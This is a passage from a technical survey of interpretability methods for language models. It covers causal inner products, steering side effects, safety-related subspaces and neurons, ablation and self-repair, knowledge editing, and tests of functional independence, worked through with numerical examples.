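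Suppose concept W has the direction (2, 1) and concept Z has (2, −1), so their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If we halve the first entry of every unembedding vector and double the first entry of every activation, every token keeps the same score, so the model behaves identically. But the two directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so their cosine is now 0. The ordinary cosine therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

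Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) proposed a "causal inner product" that avoids this problem. An inner product is causal if it places causally separable concepts at right angles. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) defines two concepts as causally separable if the output is well defined for every combination of their values. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but being a mammal and being an animal are not, because every mammal is an animal.

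The specific version that Park and colleagues used, which *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) writes out in matrix form, is

⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent procedure, which is to rescale the vectors until they vary equally in every direction and then take the ordinary dot product.

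In the example, suppose the first entries of the unembedding vectors have a variance of 4, the second entries have a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The causal inner product of the two concepts is then (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0. After the change of scale, both variances are 1 and the product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the result no longer depends on the scale.

This inner product also gives a steering direction, Σ⁻¹(2, 1) = (0.5, 1). Adding it to the final activation raises the score for concept W by 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 and changes the score for concept Z by 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Adding (2, 1) itself would raise the score for W by 5 and the score for Z by 3. The side effect at the last layer depends on the angle between the direction we add and the direction that reads out the other concept. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that separate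 concepts have right angles of this kind in a simplified model of text, provided that the trained network matches the true probabilities in the relevant contexts.

The evidence that concepts in real language models have this geometry is weaker than it first seemed. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Golechha and Nandi (2024) observed that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in such high-dimensional spaces. In addition, the causal inner product applies to concepts that the model's output words express, and the right angles it produces concern the final layer, whereas an intervention in an earlier layer passes through nonlinear processing before it reaches the output.

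### A search for a safety subspace

If a model's safe behaviour depended on a separate subspace, developers could protect that subspace while training the model on new tasks. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They began with the weights, subtracting each matrix's values before alignment training from its values after. They then ranked the directions of this difference by how much of the change each explained, and took the top directions as the candidate safety subspace.

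They then trained the aligned models further on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and measured the share of each new weight change that lay in the subspace. This share is ‖PΔ‖²/‖Δ‖², where P projects onto the subspace and Δ is the new weight change. For both kinds of training, the share grew in proportion to the size of the subspace, as it did for random subspaces. So neither the useful nor the harmful change was concentrated in the alignment directions.

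In the next test, the researchers kept only the part of each change that lay in the subspace. Llama 3.2 1B scored 2.80 for harmfulness before the harmful training and 4.07 after it, on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored 3.66 when they kept only the part of the change in the top 75% of alignment directions, and 3.56 when they used a random subspace of the same size. The top alignment directions also preserved more of the improvement in maths. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of training more effective. The difference in harmfulness is small, though, and in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, alignment directions chosen at random gave a slightly higher score than the top ones (1.92 against 1.90).

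The researchers also trained the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, then removed the alignment directions from the resulting change. This reduced both harmfulness and maths ability. It reduced harmfulness at about the same rate as removing random directions did, but reduced maths ability more sharply, so this method could not selectively remove the harm.

Weight changes could overlap even if harmful prompts produce distinct activations, so the researchers compared the activations too. They ran 5,000 prompts from each of three data sets, one of maths problems and two of harmful prompts, through the models. For each data set, they found the smallest subspace that accounted for a given share of the squared activations in a layer, then measured the overlap between pairs of subspaces. Every pair overlapped more than random subspaces would.

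That comparison with chance reveals little about safety, because any two sets of English prompts probably have a lot in common inside the same network. The second harmful set is a better comparison. If harmful prompts had their own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than either does with the maths problems. But in some cases a harmful set overlapped more with the maths problems than with the other harmful set. This counts against a large subspace that all harmful prompts use and maths problems do not.

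This test could miss a smaller or different kind of separation. Suppose harmful prompts have a value of 1 along some direction and harmless prompts have a value of −1. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, but a linear probe could distinguish them perfectly. A small subspace shared only by the harmful sets would also be hard to detect. If each of the three sets occupies 100 dimensions and all three share 80 of them, one more dimension shared by just the two harmful sets raises their overlap from 0.80 to 0.81. Differences between the harmful sets, one of which consists of hate speech, could easily hide that increase.

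Safety may also depend on a combination of features. A model might represent a dangerous topic and a request for instructions along directions that harmless prompts also use, and treat a prompt as harmful only when both are present. No linear subspace would then be specific to harmful prompts. The study is therefore good evidence that isolating the subspaces it tested would not protect safety, but it does not rule out that some other direction distinguishes harmful prompts.

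### Cross-effect matrices

A more direct way to measure side effects is to steer along the direction for one concept and score many behaviours. Repeating this for each concept gives a cross-effect matrix, in which the entry Mᵢⱼ is the change in behaviour j per unit of steering along the direction for concept i. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the other entries are the side effects. This matrix resembles the source-by-target matrix for neuron removal, but it measures the effects of adding a direction rather than removing neurons.

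Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted directions for ten personality traits from language models. For each trait, they averaged the activations while the model expressed the trait and subtracted the average while it suppressed it. They then steered along the "nervous" direction and had another language model rate the answers from 0 to 100:

| Steering coefficient | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
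|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

At a coefficient of 2, the score for "nervous" rose by 83.8 points and the score for "careless" by 15.4, a spillover of 15.4/83.8, or about 0.18. At a coefficient of 1, the spillover was 7.7/32.6, or about 0.24. The ratio varies because the scores do not rise linearly with the coefficient, so a spillover figure should be reported with the coefficient used.

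Steering along the "nervous" direction with a coefficient of 1 raised the careless score from 2.8 to 10.5, a much smaller side effect than its cosine of 0.60 with the "careless" direction might suggest. Steering along the "careless" direction with the same coefficient raised the score from 2.8 to 83.8.

Feng and colleagues describe another pair of traits as causally independent. While they steered towards "outgoing" by a fixed amount, each additional unit of "compassionate" raised agreeableness by 5.3 points and extraversion by 0.6 points on average. This is a small spillover of 0.11 (0.6/5.3), but agreeableness was already at 91 out of 100, which left little room for the intended effect. A matrix also contains only the behaviours that someone chose to measure. When the researchers tested the steered models on harmful requests, steering towards "inventive" raised the share of unsafe answers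 from 25.3% to 29.8%.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built much larger matrices, with 67 behaviours in each of three models. They steered with every direction that reliably changed its own behaviour, using five strengths, and fitted a line to each behaviour's score. Between 33% and 50% of the off-diagonal entries, which measure effects on other behaviours, were statistically significant. The median size of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, depending on the model, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007.

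Most of these effects followed a few patterns. One, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in each matrix. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. So two behaviours can be linked because both depend on a general style of answering, even if they have no specific connection.

The side effects were also often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. No cosine can predict this asymmetry, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. Ordinary cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%.

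### Steering with the overlap removed

If overlap between directions causes the side effects, removing the overlap should prevent them. Researchers can remove it by taking the steering vector for one behaviour and subtracting its component along the other behaviour's direction, which leaves the two at right angles. Two studies have tried this with behaviours that tend to occur together.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately linked behaviours by training Qwen3.5-9B on documents about fictional characters, each with two distinctive behaviours. One character loved owls and acacia trees, another studied quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, and the third explained science in the style of a rubber duck and discouraged human friendships. Training on the documents alone did not make the model show any character's second behaviour. But when the researchers steered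 the trained model towards the first behaviour, the second appeared in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of answers respectively. It did not appear when they steered the original model, which had not been trained on the documents.

After the researchers removed the second behaviour's direction from the steering vector, that behaviour still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of answers. These are the highest rates among many layers and steering strengths, and each is probably based on only ten questions, so the small changes after removal mean little. It matters more that the effect persisted. The first behaviour may activate a representation of the whole character in later layers, which then produces the second. The removed direction may also not have been the only one that could produce the second behaviour.

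Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, studied a link between giving in to unsupported objections and responding to evidence, which arises in ordinary training. Models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects without evidence, a form of sycophancy that developers want to reduce without making models ignore real evidence. The researchers computed one direction from the average change in activation after a follow-up message with an unsupported objection, and another from the average change after one with supporting evidence. The cosine between the two directions was around 0.6 in four models.

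Some of this similarity may be unrelated to sycophancy, because any follow-up message changes the activations. If a shared change accounted for 60% of the squared length of each direction, and the remaining parts were at right angles to each other, the cosine would be 0.6. Comparing both messages with a neutral follow-up would help separate this shared change from the behaviours.

Ma and colleagues removed each direction's component along the other and compared steering before and after this change in 36 combinations of model, location and objective. They called a combination selective if steering improved the response to evidence in both of the ways they presented the evidence, without increasing unsupported changes of answer. The number of selective combinations rose from 5 to 10 of the 36. In one model the number fell from 2 to 1, and in another the original directions gave the best result.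 The experiment used only one set of questions, so the improvement may not carry over to others.

The procedure places each new direction at right angles to the other behaviour's original direction, as the steering direction (0.5, 1) was to (2, −1) in the last-layer example. If the original directions have a cosine of 0.6, the new ones have a cosine of −0.6, so they are not at right angles to each other. The procedure prevents spillover only if later layers read the behaviours along the original directions and do not mix them afterwards.

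In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) showed that two directions at right angles can still alter each other's expression in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction does not affect the other.

Random pairs of directions provide a baseline for tests of interaction as well as for angles. In the study of moral judgements, the score for how much the order of steering mattered was 0.719, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 random pairs. Shi reports p < 0.0001, but the score was at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, so about 8 of them depended on order less. The probability of such a low score by chance is therefore closer to 0.08, which is weak evidence that the two directions are unusually independent.

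### Dictionary coherence and failed interventions

Right angles should still help when later layers use simple linear readouts. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf prove a limit on how badly an intervention can fail in that case. Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores d features, whose strengths are Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d), as the activation DZ. The matrix D is the dictionary, and its column fⱼ is the direction of feature j, with length one. The mean self-coherence of the dictionary is the average squared cosine between two different features:

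μ(D) = (1/(d(d − 1))) Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ (fⱼ·fₖ)².

Now add δ to the strength of feature j. Let Yⱼ be the output probabilities if the readings of all other features stay the same, and let Ŷⱼ be the probabilities that actually result. Averaged over all d features, the expected squared difference satisfies

(1/d) Σⱼ E‖Yⱼ − Ŷⱼ‖² ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)Z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (d − 1) μ(D).

A is the matrix that converts feature strengths into the scores behind the output probabilities, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. G = DᵀD contains the dot products of all pairs of features and equals the identity matrix I if the features are all at right angles. E is the average over inputs. The first term on the right comes from interference present before the intervention, and the second from the intervention itself.

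In the earlier triangle of three features, the cosines are all −0.5, so μ(D) is 0.25 and (d − 1)μ(D) is 0.5. Adding δ to one feature changes the linear readings of the other two by −0.5δ each. The squared changes sum to 0.5δ², which equals (d − 1)μ(D)δ².

However, this term cannot be small when a dictionary has many more features than dimensions. The Welch bound implies that (d − 1)μ(D) is at least d/m − 1. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum is 27.4. Random directions would give about 28.4, so training can undo clustering among the features but can hardly lower the value below that of random directions. The squared difference between two lists of probabilities never exceeds 2, so with this dictionary the theorem is uninformative unless ‖A‖²δ² is below about 0.15. The theorem explains how coherence can cause side effects, but it is too loose to predict their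 size in a large model.

Miller and colleagues also tested the idea in Gemma 2 2B. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features after layer 13 of 26 and trained it with a penalty on the squared dot products between features. They then trained the rest of the model to work with the autoencoder. In each of four versions with different penalty strengths, they found features for 12 male first names. On 30 maths problems, they replaced each name's feature with the feature for each of the other names, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests.

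The penalty made the intended change more reliable, as the new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without it and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the maths problems did not change significantly. The penalty's effect on side effects was less clear. The share of the original answer's tokens that remained, in order, after the swap was 76.3% without the penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. Unchanged accuracy is also an easy test of independence here, because a first name has no bearing on the solution to these problems. It would be harder to change a feature that the calculation uses without disturbing other steps.

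### Different vectors with the same effect

So far, we have treated each behaviour as if it had a single direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that we cannot determine that direction from the model's behaviour. A small intervention αv changes the output scores by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of rates at which the scores change with each activation. If a vector n is in the null space of J, meaning that Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, so v and v + n have the same effect to this approximation.

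Suppose that later layers of a three-dimensional network read behaviour a from the first entry and behaviour b from the second, and ignore the third. Each row of this table gives a pair of vectors that raise their own behaviours by 1:

| Vector for a | Vector for b | Cosine | Effect of steering towards a on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 0.8 | 0 |
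| (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0.5 |

The vectors in the second row have exactly the same effects as those in the first, but their cosine is high because they share a component that the network ignores. In the third row, steering towards a also raises b, but the vectors are orthogonal because the ignored component cancels the overlap. The angle between the vectors therefore doesn't show whether steering has a side effect.

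Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, using two kinds of vector. They computed one from the difference between average activations and the other from the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but classifiers gave the resulting texts similar trait scores, with average differences of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations.

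This supports a weaker claim than full equivalence. Similar scores could also arise if neither vector had much effect on the trait. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length to a steering vector moved the model's output scores 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had. Those additions were therefore not in the null space, and they changed the output in ways the trait classifiers mostly missed. The estimate that most of the activation space has no effect is also doubtful, because it comes from activations on 200 prompts, which can span at most 200 of each model's thousands of dimensions.

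If several vectors produce the same measured trait, it is risky to interpret the angles between trait vectors. The cosine between "nervous" and "careless", for example, depends on which vector the researcher's method happens to select for each. Removing one behaviour's direction from another has the same limitation, because a different vector for the first behaviour could remain.

Comparing a steering vector with the directions that later layers read is more informative than comparing it with another steering vector. Ong and colleagues used ordinary text to learn how a change in one layer affects the activations several layers later, where they applied a probe for each behaviour. Without doing any steering, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases that their method flagged as major side effects. Unlike cosine similarity, which is symmetric,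 the predicted effect of steering behaviour a on behaviour b can differ from that of steering b on a.

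## The assumptions between an overlap figure and a claim of independence

Suppose grammar and arithmetic share 2% of their selected units in a language model, and a developer concludes that it is safe to edit either one. The developer is arguing that the representations are functionally independent because they share few units. The converse is that functionally independent representations share few units, which researchers usually apply in the equivalent form that representations sharing many units are not independent. Both arguments depend on assumptions that an overlap figure does not establish.

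| Premise | What can go wrong if it is false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The lists of units are complete and stable | The missing units may be the shared ones, or new data may give different lists | Repeat the selection on new data, and look for units that matter only once others are gone |
| The basis is right | Neurons that look shared may carry separable directions, and separate heads may write to the same subspace | Search for directions or subspaces, then ablate them |
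| The units do causal work | The lists may include units whose information the network never uses | Ablate them, and compare the effect with that of matched random units |
| Separate units do different jobs, and a shared unit does the same job in both cases | Two sets may be copies of one mechanism, or one set may do two different things | Swap activations between tasks, and measure what each unit responds to |
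| Nothing downstream combines the two | Later layers may make one function depend on the other | Change the two representations separately and together |
| The network does not compensate for damage | A function may survive only because other units made up for the loss | Remove the suspected backups too |
| The test inputs include cases where both functions are active | The inputs may never reveal a dependence | Test every combination of the two |
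| The intervention leaves the network in states it normally reaches | Unnatural activations may cause the damage, or hide it | Try several replacement values, and compare them with the natural range |

The premises about downstream combination and test inputs matter mainly for the argument from low overlap to independence. The others also matter for the argument from high overlap to dependence, sometimes for opposite reasons. For example, if neurons are the wrong basis, two functions may share most of their neurons and still be independent, because a rotation can separate them, as it did in the tanh networks. Even in a suitable basis, later layers can produce the spillover that researchers have measured between orthogonal steering directions.

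### Units that matter only after damage

Researchers can miss an overlap because their lists of units are incomplete. Selection is sometimes unstable, as it was for the "hallucination neurons", but even a stable method can miss a unit that has no effect until another unit fails. The best-known case is indirect object identification, the task with Bilbo and Frodo, in GPT-2 small. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, called "name movers", help to produce the correct name. The model's margin, its score for that name minus its score for the other name in the sentence, is 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

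Gong and colleagues prove that scoring units one at a time in the intact network can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. They therefore rank heads by how much each one's ablation effect increases when the name movers are removed. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the 94% fell to about 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing. The comparison favours their method, though, because the researchers who first documented the backups had also found them by removing the name movers.

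Two tasks' lists could therefore share no heads while the tasks still depend on the same backups. To find out, a researcher would have to remove each task's main heads and repeat the selection.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

A list can also include units that carry information about a function without contributing to it. Researchers often check for this by editing the units and seeing whether behaviour changes as expected. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the place where a fact seems to be stored is also the best place to edit it.

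Hase and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher first adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which in this example lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. To edit the facts, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model states a chosen falsehood.

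In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, edits were no more successful at layers with large tracing effects. Across 652 facts, the correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. The editing method, ROME, had an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other models. A likely reason is that an edit can add a signal that outweighs the stored fact instead of altering it, and many layers can supply such a signal.

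The mismatch does not occur in every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, tracing results and editing success varied together across layers (a rank correlation of 0.98). In Dream, the best layers for editing did not match the tracing results, although three ways of locating facts agreed with one another. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a module can be important under activation patching even if its own weights do not implement the ability, because it may only pass on what earlier modules computed.

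Successful edits are also weak evidence that a function depends on the edited units. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the location of truthfulness. A simple steering vector worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each location, editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as aligning the full model. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, though none of the five had high probing accuracy.

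Editing a location can change a behaviour that does not normally depend on that location. If researchers listed every attention head where an edit could change truthfulness, and every head where an edit could change politeness, the lists might overlap heavily even if the two behaviours normally depended on mostly different heads.

Location still matters when an intervention is small and works by damaging the model. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from language models. Altering a few modules chosen by causal localisation generally reduced the knowledge much more than altering the same number chosen at random, but the advantage shrank as the number of modules grew.

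Testing a weak intervention may predict side effects better than mapping where information sits. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) compares ways to forecast what happens as an intervention gets stronger, including damage to neighbouring facts. In three models, localisation without an intervention added little to the forecast, while the response to a weak version of the intervention was much more informative. For an overlap study, this suggests making a weak edit to one function and measuring the effect on the other before relying on lists of the units associated with each.

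### One set of heads with two jobs

Two tasks can have identical lists of heads even though those heads do different things in each task. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B prompts with three numbered facts, each stating whether a particular arrow in a small diagram was present. One instruction asked about fact 1 and another about fact 2. They computed the average difference in early activations between the two instructions. They then added this difference while the written instruction still asked about fact 1, or subtracted it while the instruction asked about fact 2.

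Each model then answered the other question on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, while random changes to the same activations never altered an answer. The researchers also measured how strongly two heads in each model responded to each fact. The share of the response due to fact 2 rose by 79 and 97 percentage points in the two Gemma heads and by 69 and 92 points in the two Qwen heads, although the instruction was still about fact 1.

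The earlier head's effect on the later one also changed. Mohapatra and Bassett estimated this effect with and without the added difference, then used the estimates to predict the later head's response to a new change. Compared with using the average of both estimates, using the one from the matching condition reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but by only 5.0% in Qwen. Restoring either head alone to its original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the model's margin, so neither was very important for the answer by itself.

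These results weaken the argument from high overlap. Even when two tasks use all the same heads, an edit can change the information one task uses and leave the other task alone. In a related experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett altered the activations for a single fact and found a much larger effect on the answer when the instruction made that fact relevant. Removing a shared head could still harm both tasks, so independence here depends on whether the edit changes the information the head carries or removes the head.

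Shared units can also be a real source of conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, trained three models for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. For each kind of training, they selected the neurons whose activations changed most. The two selections shared around 15,000 neurons. They then copied the activations of these shared neurons from one trained version into the other as it wrote its answers:

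| Change in Llama 2 7B | Unsafe content (lower is safer) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model given the helpful model's activations | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Helpful model given the safety-trained model's activations | −12.9 | −3.5 |

Mistral and Gemma showed the same pattern, with smaller losses of helpfulness in the second case. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns in the same neurons. High overlap did accompany functional dependence here, but the count alone could not show that the two functions conflicted, because two functions that needed the same activations could overlap just as much. The experiment also swapped all the shared neurons at once, so a few of them may be responsible for the conflict, and separate directions within the group might still allow independent edits. The training method could only rescale neuron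 activations, whereas ordinary training can change all the weights and may distribute the changes differently.

### Different heads with the same job

The reverse case is a problem for the argument from low overlap. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts such as "The peach is in Box 1. Put the watch into Box 1. Box 1 contains the", where the model has to retrieve one object from a description and another from an instruction to put it in the box. For each kind of object, they traced a circuit with four groups of attention heads in CodeLlama-13B. One group, in the early layers, links objects to boxes and passes their positions to the later groups.

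The two circuits shared almost no heads in this early group. But when the researchers patched the heads of one circuit into the other, one group at a time, the early group was the best substitute, so its heads apparently did the same job in both circuits. The group with the most shared heads, which raises the score of the object's name, was less interchangeable. Tang and colleagues conclude that neither overlap in components nor similarity in function implies the other.

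Two copies of the same mechanism might still be functionally independent, since one could keep working after the other is removed. In these circuits, however, the copies feed into shared components. The subspace that carried position information for described objects worked just as well for objects that had been put in the box, so editing it would probably affect both. Counting early heads would miss this dependence, because it arises where their outputs meet.

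### Networks that compensate

When researchers ablate the units for function A and function B survives, they may infer that B does not use those units. But B may use them, with the rest of the network compensating for their loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of compensation in *The Hydra Effect*, using a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. On prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on another prompt. When they did this to middle layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the model's preferred word. Later attention layers contributed more to the score, and feed-forward layers that normally lower it did so less. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

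Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a similar effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much each head directly adds to the score of the correct next word with how much that score falls when the head is removed. For example, if a head adds 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the score by 0.2, the rest of the network has restored 0.3. The amount restored varied widely from word to word, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They attribute possibly 30% of the effect to normalisation, which divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the vector smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what remains.

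Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components responsible for "self-repair" are usually active before any damage, rather than switching on in response to it. In four models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. They reduced and then reversed the signal in these core neurons in steps, while measuring the contributions of later neurons and directions. Of these 81 later units, 68 responded approximately along a straight line, whereas a unit that switched on after damage would change little at first and then jump. In 52 of the 68, the contribution rose steadily as the core signal fell. Ahmad and colleagues compare such units to counterweights, because they already oppose the core neurons in the intact model and oppose them less when the core signal is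 weaker.

This explanation may not cover every backup. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task and selected units connected with words for truth and falsehood. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports more than one pattern among the backups for GPT-2's name movers. One backup head's effect on the margin grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, as we would expect of a backup. Three others had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.

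Redundancy can also make ablation and patching disagree. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues copied one name mover's activation into a run on a prompt with different names, the margin increased by 2.58. Removing the same name mover from the normal run reduced the margin by only 0.29. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) offers an explanation. If several units each carry enough signal to change a decision, patching in any one of them changes it, but ablating any one does not. The two methods also disagreed in all five cases that *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) examined in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

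B's survival may be enough for a developer who plans to ablate exactly the same units as the researchers. But compensation that varies between inputs could fail on some of them, and a later edit could remove the units that compensated. Researchers can check for these problems by reporting the spread of results across inputs as well as the average, and by ablating suspected backup units along with the original ones.

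### Replacement values outside the normal range

Ablating a neuron by setting its activation to zero may not remove its signal, because zero is also an activation value and may carry a strong signal itself. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that the midpoint, 2, indicates neither answer. Zero is on the false side of the midpoint, twice as far from it as either normal activation. Ablation therefore reverses the neuron's signal on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one.

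Replacing activations with their average has a similar problem on individual inputs. An average of 2 is the midpoint of the pair above, but for a pair with activations of 2.6 and 2.4, the midpoint is 2.5, and 2 is five times as far from it as either activation. Ahmad and colleagues therefore describe ordinary ablations as uncontrolled doses, because how much of the signal they remove or reverse depends on the data.

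Unnatural activations can also affect normalisation. When Rushing and Nanda set the output of a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M to zero, the correct word's score sometimes rose, even where the head had been increasing that score. In this model, only the normalisation step could have compensated for the head's removal.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the network's natural range. Some of these activations are harmless because later layers respond to them as they do to ordinary ones, but others can mislead researchers about how the network normally works. Two functions might therefore seem dependent because an extreme value disrupts everything, or independent because the replacement hardly weakens the signal. Testing a graded series of replacement values within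 the natural range helps researchers distinguish these cases.

### Testing both functions at once

Two functions can also look independent because no test input used both. In one of Mohapatra and Bassett's tasks, the correct answer is "true" only if two arrows are both present. If the second arrow is absent, adding the first never changes the correct answer, so a researcher who used only prompts without the second arrow would conclude that the first does not matter.

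They fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen on tasks of this kind, then made the same change to an earlier head with and without the second arrow present. When the arrow was present, the average squared response of a later head was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it was absent. So the effect of one representation depended on the other, as in the network that multiplied a by b.

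Tang and colleagues found another dependence that a narrow test could miss. Their models handled "Remove the jar from Box 2" by suppressing the word "jar" everywhere, regardless of the box. The instruction would seem to affect only Box 2 unless the test included a second jar in another box.

To measure whether two sets of units depend on each other, researchers can test a task under four conditions: with the network intact, without set A, without set B, and without both. If Y is the network's score, the interaction is

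Y(without both) − Y(without A) − Y(without B) + Y(intact).

Suppose the accuracy on a task is 90% with A and B intact, 60% without A, 85% without B and 20% without both. Removing A lowers accuracy by 30 points and removing B lowers it by 5, so if the effects were additive, accuracy without both would be 90 − 30 − 5 = 55%. The actual 20% is 35 points lower, so the interaction is −35 points.

Removing B lowers performance by 5 points when A is present but by 40 when A is absent, and removing A lowers it by 30 points when B is present but by 65 when B is absent. This suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other. A researcher who ablated only B would consider it almost irrelevant to the task.

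The same result could occur if the network tolerates a small loss of any units but fails after a larger one, as Bullinaria's networks did. To check this, we can remove A together with random units matched to B. If accuracy again falls to about 20%, B has no special role as a backup for A.

Functional independence concerns two functions, so researchers need to test a task for each. They also need to look at the effects of removing A and B separately, because the effects can be additive even when removing one representation affects the other's task, as happened with the disjoint autoencoder features.

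### Accuracy or log-odds

The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Accuracy is limited to values between 0% and 100%, so a change from 98% to 90% can require as much damage as a larger change near 50%. Log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for an accuracy of p, have no such limits. For the example above, the two scales give:

| | Accuracy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 2.20 |
| Without A | 60% | 0.41 |
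| Without B | 85% | 1.73 |
| Without both, if effects add | 55% | −0.06 |
| Without both, observed | 20% | −1.39 |
| Interaction | −35 points | −1.33 |

A log-odds value of −0.06 corresponds to an accuracy of about 49%, so the additive prediction differs between the two scales, but the interaction is negative on both. In other cases, the choice of scale changes the conclusion. Suppose accuracy is 98% intact, 90% without A and 90% without B. If the effects are additive, the predicted accuracy without both is 82% on the accuracy scale but 62% on the log-odds scale. If the observed accuracy is 62%, the interaction is −20 points in accuracy, which suggests backup, but about zero in log-odds. If it is 75%, the interaction is −7 points in accuracy but +0.60 in log-odds.

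Chance performance creates another limit. If a task has two possible answers and removing either set A or set B reduces accuracy from 90% to 50%, removing both will probably also give about 50%. If the effects were additive, accuracy would fall to 10%, so the interaction is +40 percentage points, even if A and B contribute in entirely separate ways.

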